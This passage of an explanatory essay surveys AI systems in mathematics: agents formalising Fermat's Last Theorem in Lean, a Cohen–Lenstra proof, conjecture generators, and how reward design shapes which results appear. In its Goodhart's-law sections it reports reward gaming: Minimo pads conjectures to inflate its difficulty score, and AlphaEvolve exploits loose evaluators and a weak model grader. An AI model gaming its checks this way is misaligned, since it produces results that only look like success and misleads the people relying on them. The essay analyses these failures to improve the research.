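Although the proof was already known, the agents still had to break it into statements small enough to prove and choose definitions that would fit together. A research paper can cite a deep theorem in one line, but Lean requires either a proof of it or an explicit assumption. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

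The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform for organising formal proofs. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped to build the platform, describes it as centred on a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem was the root. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, this one-line statement was the only mathematics or Lean that a person wrote. An agent could prove a statement by showing that it followed from others, which then needed their own proofs. The agents used the graph of statements to decide what to attempt next. People occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, soon.

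This arrangement gave the agents thousands of small successes on the way to a large one, but it also let them waste effort. Lean accepts a proof that G follows from L even if L is false, and then no one can complete the proof of G by that route. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, but another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about.

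Some goals were also stronger than necessary. On the fourth day, an agent looked at a lemma that another agent had expected to take a few days. The lemma covered a whole class of curves, and its proof needed Ribet's theorem, estimated at months of work in the project's plan. The agent found a shortcut for the Frey curve, the one that matters for Fermat's theorem.

The agents often misjudged how hard a step would be. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had estimated at weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. These estimates matter in a search with a fixed target because they affect which route the agents try first.

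When the agents proved the last open statement on the eleventh day, the rest of the tree closed within seconds. The platform then held about 30,300 proved theorems. The proof of Fermat's theorem uses 29,511 of them, so fewer than 3% went unused. That figure doesn't count abandoned attempts, but it shows how closely the work followed its target.

The run used about six billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of the Navier–Stokes total. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison gives only a rough indication of how many tokens a known route can save.

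### Cohen–Lenstra: a target approached in stages

Whole numbers greater than 1 break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we also allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. Mathematicians measure this failure with a finite group called the class group. For a prime ℓ, its ℓ-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity element when ℓ copies are combined.

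In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that for every odd prime ℓ, the ℓ-torsion has an average size of 2 across the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports on a proof of the case ℓ = 5, which Google DeepMind released in December. Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

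The agents reached the exact value in stages, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly like X^(1/4), where X limits the size of the fields under study. Cogentic first reduced this to a power of log X, then proved that the average stays below a fixed constant. The research team pushed it to look for the exact value, and it showed that the average is greater than 1 and finally that it is 2. Each intermediate result follows from the final theorem, so the stages resemble AlphaProof's easier variants, except that they were also new results.

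The agents' main idea was to replace one difficult condition with two easier ones. If we write the group's operation as addition, an element x belongs to the 5-torsion when 5x = 0. This is equivalent to having an element y with 2x = y and 2y = −x, because together these give 4x = −x. This turns a problem of degree five into two linked problems of degree three, which fit a geometric method that Manjul Bhargava had used for ℓ = 3. The agents then used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of moving systems, to show that the remaining errors average out to zero.

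In August, Gangloff had expected current systems to work backward with known constructions but not to invent a connecting object such as the Frey curve. The Cohen–Lenstra proof falls between these two. Bhargava's method and ergodic theory already existed, but the agents had to find the pair of relations that made them useful for this problem.

Cogentic also divides decisions differently from the system in *Thinking Like a Mathematician*. Its coordinator sends several independent provers in different directions, but must not guess the answer or favour a route. One set of reviewers examines each draft, and another compares the drafts to find mistakes they share. Both sets of reviewers treat every step as wrong until they have a proof of it. If they reject a draft, the system still saves any lemma that holds up and records dead ends so later attempts can avoid them. Cogentic relies more on variety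 and criticism, while the other system relies on a coordinator with enough mathematical judgement to replace a bad goal. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches on the same problem with the same model.

Pagano's largest mathematical contribution came after the agents had proved their fixed target, the case ℓ = 5. According to 新智元, Pagano worked out the idea behind their proof and turned it into a method for any odd prime, then gave the method to the agents to use on other problems. They found a new proof of the 1971 theorem and a better upper bound for ℓ = 7. They also proved the main result of a second, 70-page paper. That result implies that the size of the class group is a multiple of 3 in a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

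## Systems that propose their own statements

People chose the starting statement for every search in the previous section. A system that is not given a statement has to generate its own candidates and select which are worth pursuing.

True statements are easy to produce. *Automated Theorem Generation in First-Order Logic by Construction from Triangular Standard Contradictions* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates theorems in bulk without searching for proofs. The method starts from a set of statements that cannot all be true together, but can be if any one of them is removed. The statements "it is raining", "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet" form such a set. The first two imply the opposite of the third, that the street is wet. The method does the same with much larger sets, and every result is a theorem by construction. Xu and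 colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the theorems are interesting.

Programs that look for interesting statements go back to the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician (AM). It arrived at the definition of a prime number and conjectured that whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. AM did not try to prove its conjectures. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) explains that AM evaluated them using a set of principles and evidence it had collected. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). It kept a new inequality only if the inequality gave a tighter bound than the existing ones for at least one graph in its collection. Simon Colton's HR built new concepts from old ones and passed its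 conjectures to other programs, which looked for proofs and counterexamples.

Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning, challenged the field to find worthwhile theorems automatically. The MATHsAiD project later worked towards this goal by generating conjectures from human-supplied axioms and definitions and trying to prove them.

### Training a conjecturer and a prover together

In newer systems, a conjecturer proposes statements, a prover tries to prove them, and both learn from the results. The conjecturer tries to find statements that the prover can only just prove, since these are the most useful for training.

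Poesia and colleagues built such a system, called Minimo. It starts with the axioms of one small area of mathematics and an untrained language model, which both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. An untrained model would normally produce gibberish, so the program restricts it to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. In each round the system writes 200 conjectures, searches for proofs and trains on what it finds.

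Minimo measures the difficulty of a statement by how unlikely the model was to produce its proof p, which consists of steps a₁ to aₙ:

difficulty = −log π(p) = −(log π(a₁) + log π(a₂) + … + log π(aₙ))

Here π(aᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to step aᵢ. The system labels a statement "hard" if its proof is among the least likely 10%, "trivial" if it is among the most likely 50%, and "easy" otherwise. The model learns to write statements that match a given label, and the system then requests harder ones. As the prover improves, old statements become easier, so the conjecturer has to keep finding new ones.

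At first the prover succeeds on only 10–20% of the conjectures, but the system also learns from failed attempts. While trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, for example, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, and it then trains on the attempt as a successful proof of that statement. When Poesia and colleagues switched this feature off, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy statements.

Minimo ran for five rounds each in logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture it generated grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The system also got better at proving human-written theorems it had not trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a teaching game about the natural numbers. It could prove by induction that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 only after the last round. These theorems are elementary, but the results show that practice on problems a system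 makes for itself can help it solve problems from elsewhere.

The self-made problems were less impressive. The group theory conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that for every element g of a group,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

The symbol e stands for the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Without the superfluous e's, the conclusion of the nine-step proof is e = (g⁻¹)², which is also its assumption.

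The difficulty formula can rate a proof padded in this way as harder than a short proof that needs an unusual idea. If the model gives each of nine routine steps a probability of one in three, the whole proof has a probability of about one in 20,000. A two-step proof with one such routine step and one idea that the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 3,000, so it counts as easier. Poesia and colleagues attribute the padding to Minimo's fixed library. Because the system can't save a theorem for later use or introduce a definition, it mostly makes statements harder by making them longer.

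The Self-play Theorem Prover in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses a similar loop for a different purpose. Language models that alternate between writing proofs and training on the correct ones soon stop improving, because too few of their attempts succeed. The system's conjecturer therefore supplies extra exercises, which, according to *Bourbaki* (2025), the prover works on alongside the original training theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse, and that training can become unstable as the mix of problems changes.

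*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses when self-play can extend the range of provable theorems. It points out that the conjecturer and the prover cooperate. The conjecturer is more like a teacher setting homework than an opponent in the usual kind of self-play, where a system competes against itself, as in chess.

The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that an agent's motivation can come from inside the agent and still serve an outside purpose. The Self-play Theorem Prover chooses its own exercises, but its purpose is to become better at proving theorems that people give it. Whether a statement is hard but provable is a reasonable measure of how much the prover can learn from it, but this need not have any connection with what mathematicians would want to know.

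### Rediscovering a known concept

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a system could find a concept that mathematicians already value. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The sum V − E + F is also 2 for any other polyhedron without holes, but it is 0 for one shaped like a picture frame. Henri Poincaré explained the difference in 1895 with an equation that holds for all such surfaces:

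V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

The numbers on the right are Betti numbers, which come from a theory called homology. For these two shapes, b₀ counts the separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes, and b₂ is 1. The cube gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the frame gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted their system to connect the two sides of the equation without being given either side.

The system receives numerical data on many surfaces made of triangles. A conjecturing agent fits short formulas to parts of the data and combines them into a logical statement. A sceptical agent sets the weight of each surface and is rewarded for keeping the first agent from reaching a provable statement. A prover working in Lean scores each statement 1 or 0, and a round ends with a proof or after fifty attempts.

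To find out which parts mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results for spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces:

| Version | Different formulas per statement | Statements using b₁ | Proved statements using b₁ or V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.27 | 5.67% | 12.72% |
| No reward for proof | 1.15 | 3.24% | 7.02% |
| No sceptical agent | 0.71 | 4.63% | 5.90% |
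| Formula fitting without learning | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |

On a wider set of surfaces, including some made of several pieces, the full system proved that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. This result follows from Poincaré's equation and uses every term in it. On the simpler set, the system proved only that V − E + F is not 0 when b₁ is 0, although the value is 2.

Aggarwal and colleagues could judge the output fairly objectively by looking for known formulas. But they had chosen the ingredients, which were the dimensions, ranks and nullities of matrices that describe how the triangles fit together. They acknowledge that recognising the importance of this algebra was itself a historical breakthrough. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can select and combine the right ingredients once it has them.

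They also gave the data for spheres and doughnuts to five commercial language models and asked for a mathematically interesting formula. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 attempts, and the other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, never did. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable 5.2 succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. Without that hint, Claude Opus 4.8 once offered a formula that held for about 45% of the data and related it to neighbouring fractions in number theory.

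The language models had a harder task than Aggarwal's system. They had to interpret unlabelled columns of numbers in words, while his system only had to output a formula for people to interpret. In one answer, Astra identified the sum V − E + F and connected it with its usual name, the Euler characteristic, but the answer did not count as a success because it left out the algebraic interpretation.

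### Conjectures for working mathematicians

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, rely on judges because a system that looks for new research questions can't be marked against a known answer. They give an AI agent a research paper and ask it for one new conjecture that an expert would consider worth working on. The agent follows citations to related papers and breaks each theorem into its setting, assumptions and conclusion. It then builds a graph of what changed from one theorem to the next and uses the graph to suggest a further change.

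One of the papers is about Wythoff's version of Nim, in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as winning or losing, the losing positions far from the changes still follow the original pattern, shifted by a whole number.

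Two agents, one with a graph and one without, tested whether this also holds for a family of related games. Both found that whole-number shifts did not match their simulations. The agent without a graph concluded that the result held only for the ordinary game and proposed a refinement for that game. The agent with the graph followed references to a 2009 paper by Urban Larsson, in which certain changes to the related games lead to fractional shifts. The agent then conjectured a formula for every finite change to every game in the family.

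Kambhamettu and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on 30 papers. Three language models from different companies judged which conjecture in each pair could contribute more to the field. The graph-building agent's conjecture won 50 of the 90 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 11. Chance could explain this difference, since an analysis that counts each paper once gives p = 0.13. Treating all 90 judgements as independent gives p = 0.02, but the three models judged the same pairs.

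A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers also compared the conjectures for those papers, without knowing which agent had produced each one. The mathematician preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture for 8 of the 12, but choosing at random would give 8 or more about one time in five.

The language models rated the graph-building agent's conjectures as more significant, ambitious and insightful than the other agent's, but less plausible. They favoured the other agent on plausibility 84 times to 39. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures, so it is unknown whether the graph-building agent found deeper questions or just made bolder guesses.

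*MECA* describes a system that develops a conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it. The system records each argument's assumptions, conclusion and any gaps. For example, an argument may show that two versions of an algorithm give similar results as long as neither leaves a certain region, but still lack a proof that they stay inside it. Other agents check the arguments and judge whether the question has research value. Instead of maximising a single number, the system accepts a conjecture once the arguments settle a substantial part of it and leave one to three precise gaps.

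In one of two tests, MECA's developers chose 20 papers published after 2023 and gave the system seven older papers on each topic, to see how much of the new result it could reconstruct. An independent evaluator awarded points for matching the result's setting, assumptions, conclusion, numerical details and limits. MECA averaged 69 points out of 100, against 48 for a simpler system that repeatedly revised a draft. MECA showed some ability to anticipate what mathematicians go on to prove, but the developers had used each new paper to select the topic and define the task.

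For the second test, MECA produced 100 conjectures of its own, and the developers gave each to the proof-writing system QED for up to five hours. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. The developers attributed 44 of the open cases to technical difficulty and found defects, such as missing assumptions, in the other 10. They count the remaining 90 conjectures as successes, including those QED refuted or could not resolve. This is a fair test of whether a conjecture is precise enough to work on, but a precise and pointless conjecture would also pass.

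*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* has the most ambitious aim, to find successors to the Riemann hypothesis. It measures "problem taste" with three scores out of ten, for how foundational, novel and potentially significant a conjecture is. OpenAI's GPT Pro both wrote and scored 20 candidates. The one it ranked highest, about random constraint problems, received 8.5 on all three.

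The developers then tested the candidates in Lean. A candidate passed if Lean accepted it as a well-formed statement, a search of Mathlib did not settle it, and an automatic tactic could not prove it. All 20 passed, including one that was a list of possible research directions. The developers describe it as "not a single conjecture", and GPT Pro had given it 2 out of 10 on every scale.

The Lean code helps explain this. The printed statements all have the same form, "for every object X, if X belongs to a certain class and has certain features, then a certain relation holds." Labels such as "C012.proxy_object" appear where a reader would expect mathematics. Such a statement contains almost nothing an automatic tactic could use to prove it, yet the developers treat the tactic's failure as a sign that the candidate is not trivial.

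### Does the case for novelty search apply to mathematics?

Lehman and Stanley's experiments with mazes and walking robots are part of a wider argument against fixed objectives. Reaching a difficult goal usually takes a series of intermediate discoveries, or stepping stones. Many of these don't resemble the goal, so a search that scores candidates by closeness to the goal will discard them. A search that keeps whatever is new is more likely to still have them when they become useful.

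The history of Fermat's Last Theorem fits this argument. Anyone who judged the modularity conjecture in 1960 by its use for proving that theorem would have scored it zero, because Frey didn't connect the two until the 1980s. But fixed problems also produce concepts. Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of groups, which came out of centuries of attempts to extend the quadratic formula to equations of higher degree and mattered more in the end than the theorem that settled the question.

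A proof checker's verdict stays at 0 until the whole proof is correct, so it never shows false progress, as a dead end near the exit of a maze can. Developers make up for the lack of partial feedback by adding estimates, such as AlphaProof's ratings of unfinished proofs, and these can mislead the search. If they undervalue an unusual but necessary step, the search may never try it.

The sizes of the two search spaces help explain why Barkeshli and colleagues accept a simple reward for new states in a maze but not in mathematics. A maze of 100 by 100 squares has only 10,000 positions, so a robot that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the exit. In mathematics, 20 symbols can form about ten trillion strings of length ten. Even if only one in a thousand is a well-formed statement, that leaves ten billion, and longer strings add far more.

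It is also hard to define what counts as new. The equations V − E + F = 2 and V + F = E + 2 are equivalent, but a program that compares symbols would treat them as different. Aggarwal and colleagues found many such restatements in their system's output.

Their experiment gives some direct evidence on whether variety helps. Formula fitting without learning produced more varied formulas than the version without a sceptical agent (0.96 per statement against 0.71), but it never found b₁. The version without a reward for proof produced even more varied formulas (1.15), but used b₁ less often than the version without a sceptical agent. The full system produced the most varied formulas and did best. Variety seems to have helped when the system could also learn from proofs, but little otherwise. This is one experiment on one known concept, and the margins of error for some of these versions overlap.

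The results of autumn 2026 weigh against the strongest form of Lehman and Stanley's argument, that pursuing an ambitious goal directly is usually a poor way to reach it. AI systems solved the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, two of the most ambitious goals in mathematics, by working on them directly. But the systems could draw on generations of mathematics, much of it developed by people with other aims. Open exploration may still be necessary to create stepping stones, even if a targeted search is better at using them.

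### When an interest measure becomes the objective

The main objection to open search is that it replaces one objective with another. A system without a target needs a measure of how interesting a statement is, and it will look for whatever scores highest, including statements that score well only because the measure is flawed.

Even an accurate measure can fail when good statements are rare. Suppose that one statement in a thousand is worth knowing, and that the measure recognises every one of these but also gives a high score to one worthless statement in a hundred. Out of 100,000 statements, 100 good ones and 999 worthless ones would then receive a high score, so about ten out of every eleven high-scoring statements would be worthless. Training makes this worse if the worthless kind is easier to produce, because the system learns to produce more of it.

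Minimo's padded conjecture is one example of the problem. Using a proof checker as a guide rail does not prevent it, because the padded statement is true. Aggarwal's system proved that E = E. It also proved a statement that assumes both b₁ = 0 and b₁ = 2. The proof is valid because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, but the theorem applies to no surface.

One remedy is to screen out trivial statements. Aggarwal's system withholds the reward from formulas that hold for every surface in the data, and adds those it notices to the list of known facts. The method of Xu and colleagues ensures that a statement's assumptions don't contradict each other. Such screens take little effort and are worth having, but each catches only the kind of triviality its designers thought of. The 20 candidates for major conjectures also show that a vague statement can pass a screen for the wrong reason.

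Human judges can recognise kinds of triviality that nobody has listed, but they are too slow to score millions of statements during training. Language models are fast enough, and in the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues their majority verdict matched the mathematician's on 9 of the 12 papers. This is only moderate agreement, since coin tosses would match on about 6. Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that such judges may favour conjectures that sound ambitious. A system trained on their scores could learn to produce such conjectures. Rewarding provability alone may instead favour routine consequences of known results.

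Another approach is to measure how useful a theorem is in later proofs. If a theorem takes L steps to prove and n later proofs each use it in a single step, then storing it replaces nL steps with L + n, which saves

nL − L − n

steps. A theorem with a nine-step proof that ten later proofs use saves 90 − 9 − 10 = 71 steps. Minimo's padded theorem also has a nine-step proof, but if no later proof uses it, the saving is −9. This measure gives no credit for length or for grand language.

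A system that also chooses the later theorems could still inflate the number by writing more statements that need the one it has stored. Reuse is therefore a safer measure when the later theorems come from outside. Xu and colleagues mention a roughly similar benchmark, which tests whether a model's theorems help with later proofs. The disadvantage is that the people who select those proofs also influence what counts as interesting.

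One way to judge a definition is by compression, meaning how much shorter it makes a body of mathematics to write down. The definition of a group, for example, lets one proof cover numbers, symmetries and ways of shuffling cards. Aggarwal and colleagues agree that important concepts often compress data in this way, but describe the existing attempts to define what is interesting through information theory or geometry as theoretical or rudimentary.

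A system could also learn its interest measure. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses a function I(m, S) to score a new definition or statement m given the theory S that the system has built so far, so the same item can be valuable early on and redundant later. The system uses I as its immediate reward, while an outer process searches for the version of I that earns the most external reward in the long run. People no longer have to write the measure by hand, but someone still has to choose the external reward.

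Aggarwal and colleagues propose not measuring how interesting a concept is, because they think interesting concepts can emerge when agents pursue simpler goals, such as finding a provable statement or preventing one. Their system used Betti numbers without being rewarded for it, but they had selected the data and ingredients with a known concept in mind and knew what to look for in the results. Two of them are now working with another researcher on a similar experiment about three-dimensional spaces.

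## How the reward shapes which results are found

Minimo's padded conjecture is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An improbable proof was a fair sign of a difficult statement until Minimo began searching for improbable proofs, which it could easily get by padding its conjectures.

In the law's regressional form, the measure is right on average but contains random error. Suppose experts rate open problems for importance, and a laboratory works on the ones with the highest ratings. Those problems are at the top partly because they are important and partly because the experts happened to overrate them. If importance follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the errors follow one with an average of 0 and the same standard deviation, then a problem rated r has an expected importance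 of

5 + (r − 5) × 2² / (2² + 2²)

A problem rated 9 is therefore worth 7 on average. The laboratory overestimates what it will get, but it is still right to prefer problems with higher ratings.

In the adversarial form, someone raises the measure without raising the thing it stands for, as when a school drills its pupils on past exam papers. A search program can do the same damage without intent, because it returns a loophole if that scores higher than any legitimate answer. A longer search can make the result worse by finding such a loophole.

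It is very hard to get an incorrect proof past a proof checker, although the statement it checks may not be the intended one. A checker can reward only what it can check, and people who rely on it tend to set problems it can handle. The reward therefore influences which results appear, even when all of them are true.

### Constructions that a program can score

For some problems, a short program can check the answer without a formal proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this property. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But the program can check only grids, so a proof that no such grid exists would earn no reward.

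Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which they could state as finding the largest or smallest value of some quantity. For each problem, a person writes an evaluator, a program that scores any candidate, and these scores steer the search. AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs, picks some of the better ones, and has a language model write altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best become the starting point for the next round.

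AlphaEvolve alters programs because many elegant mathematical objects can be described in short code, while most inelegant near misses cannot. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. This mode tends to produce a record for one case. In generaliser mode, the program has to produce an object for any given size and its score is an average over many sizes, so this mode tends to produce a pattern that people can study.

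Generaliser mode worked well on Kakeya sets. Take a cube of p × p × p points, where p is a prime and lines that leave one side come back in on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The formula slightly improves on the best earlier bound.

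Across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved it in several, and fell short in others. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. On one problem, about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, AlphaEvolve could beat the published bound for as little as a few dollars in language model fees. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system was good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to look for, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea.

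The design of the score mattered even when the goal stayed the same. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch each other. Georgiev and colleagues based the score on the distances between cylinders instead of the number of pairs that touch, and the search was faster and more successful. With a count, moving two cylinders closer together doesn't improve the score until they touch.

AlphaEvolve exploited loose evaluators, a behaviour Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". This happened, for example, when an evaluator checked only selected points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. In an invented example, a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points but falls to −1 halfway between them. If functions like this score better than valid ones, AlphaEvolve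 will keep them. Some evaluators relied on answers from a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve also exploited that model's mistakes. Closing the loopholes did not always help, because the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that met every condition.

AlphaEvolve fits the guide-rail definition only in a narrow sense, because people fix both the score and the family of statements. People did most of the open exploration when they looked at the results. Two of the constructions led Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and co-author of the study, to write further papers. On one of these problems, people improved AlphaEvolve's construction by simplifying it by hand.

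### Statements that fit the library

When Lean supplies the reward, the easiest problems to set are those whose definitions are already in Mathlib. In *MathWorld Unsolved Problems*, Stephan (2026) suggested open problems to the contributors to Formal Conjectures, a collection of conjectures written in Lean. Another contributor replied that some of them were "do-able with current mathlib". This kind of selection happens before any AI system attempts a problem, and it favours areas that Lean's users have already formalised.

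The library can also limit which proofs a system completes. After AlphaEvolve found the three-dimensional Kakeya sets, a second Google system, Deep Think, proved the formula for their size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues report that this worked only because Mathlib already contained everything the proof needed. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

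This effect is probably weaker now. Anthropic's agents wrote much of the missing mathematics when they formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. In OpenAI's October release, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). A laboratory can therefore pursue and publish results without such a proof, but then it needs people or other models to check them.

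### Questions with a yes or no answer

A checker also works only on questions that a proof can settle. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026) gives an example of what this leaves out. The number ζ(3) is the sum of the reciprocals of the positive cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …. Leonhard Euler showed that the same sum with squares equals π²/6, but found no such formula for cubes. Roger Apéry later proved that ζ(3) is irrational, meaning it is not a ratio of two whole numbers.

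Whether ζ(3) is irrational is a yes-or-no question, and Lean could check a proof of either answer. Calegari wants to know what ζ(3) is, and considers its irrationality "a mere shadow" of that problem. The structural explanation he describes uses a large conjectural theory that connects numbers like ζ(3) with geometry. Apéry's proof has inspired him for more than thirty years, much less for its conclusion than for its hints of a still unknown theory. Calegari also mentions John Conway's favourite question about the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries: why does it exist? Mathematicians have proved that it exists, but such a proof does not explain why.

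A reward for a yes or no answer also gives nothing for partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a strip. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that they all lie in the middle three quarters of the strip, where earlier results had excluded only narrowing regions at the edges. A system rewarded only for settling the Riemann hypothesis would have received nothing for this proof. To reward it, someone has to think of the weaker statement and set it as a separate target.

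People can avoid this problem by counting partial answers. OpenAI did so in October, when it reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. But then someone must decide how much credit to give a special case.

### Results that are easy to count

Counting solved problems gives them all equal credit, whatever their importance. Suppose a laboratory can make 1,000 attempts and has to choose between two kinds of problem.

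| | Chance of success per attempt | Worth of a solution | Expected number solved | Expected total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 20% | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Harder problems | 2% | 15 | 20 | 300 |

A laboratory that counts results will choose the easier problems, because they yield ten times as many. A laboratory that cares about the total worth of its results will choose the harder problems if a hard solution is worth more than ten easy ones, but nobody has measured their relative worth.

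The same calculation applies to training. Under the simple rule used earlier, the system changes only after a success, in proportion to the reward. If every success earns 1, the easier problems change the system 200 times and the harder ones 20 times. If each hard solution earns 15 instead, the harder problems have the greater total effect, 300 against 200, but it comes from a few large, unpredictable steps.

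That unpredictability gives laboratories another reason to prefer easier problems. With 1,000 attempts, the harder problems will still be worth less than 200 about one time in fifteen. With 100 attempts, a laboratory has a 13% chance of solving none of the harder problems, but it will almost certainly have some solutions to easier problems to announce.

Something similar happened with Paul Erdős's problems. In an interview with Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, Tao distinguished a small core of well-known Erdős problems that mathematicians want to solve from a long tail of obscure ones. He said AI had been very good at working through the tail and solving the easiest. Headlines that count solved Erdős problems treat both groups alike. By autumn, however, AI systems were also solving famous problems, so the preference for easy results did not keep laboratories away from hard ones. Fame is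 also easy to count. For example, the October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important.

### Which kinds of problem AI has solved

In early August 2026, nearly all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, mentions the disproofs of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane and of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. An OpenAI model had also constructed the first non-sofic group, a group that cannot be approximated by shuffles of finite sets. A fourth result concerned the smallest number of points for which colouring every connecting line with one of k colours always produces a triangle of a single colour. For two colours the answer is 6, and the model found colourings that show the number grows faster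 than exponentially in k.

Gowers, a Fields medalist, first asks what makes something a counterexample. Logical form does not decide it. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin proved that there is a positive constant c such that, in every dimension n, two spaces are at least cn apart by a certain measure of distance. Both statements begin with "there is", but mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. The hard part of Vinogradov's proof was finding three primes for any given large odd number, and N was almost a by-product. Gluskin had to find the two spaces themselves, which he did by choosing them at random.

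Gowers doubts that language models have a special talent for proving statements that begin with "there is". He thinks they benefit from knowing a great deal of mathematics and being able to make many failed attempts. These strengths suit some ways of finding an example, such as going through a stock of standard ones or choosing one at random. They help less when a mathematician has to guess an object, work out why it fails, and adjust the guess, because this takes judgement about whether an approach is making progress. In August, Gowers found ChatGPT weak at this. It would often announce that it had reduced a question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but less so after five such reductions without obvious progress.

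The pattern changed within eight weeks. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of October's 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, and the rest as general proofs. This is compatible with Gowers's observation, because he was writing about the most famous results and they counted all of them. Given the difficulty with Vinogradov and Gluskin, another reader might also sort the results differently. But some of the most famous results since August have been general proofs too. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, and the Cohen–Lenstra result concerns an average over infinitely many number systems. The Navier–Stokes solution, however, is a construction.

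Success has also varied by field, though the evidence here is two experts' impressions rather than a count. Calegari writes that the October release made "barely a dent" in the central problems of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that links number theory with other areas. For the probabilist Hugo Duminil-Copin, by contrast, the release covered every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

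Calculating a success rate for each field would also require the number of failures in that field. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, roughly 9%. A field may have few results because it was difficult for the model or because few of the attempted problems came from it. For example, if a model solves one in ten problems of every kind, and its list has 3,000 constructions and 1,000 general statements, three quarters of its results will be constructions.

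### Reward, ability and training data

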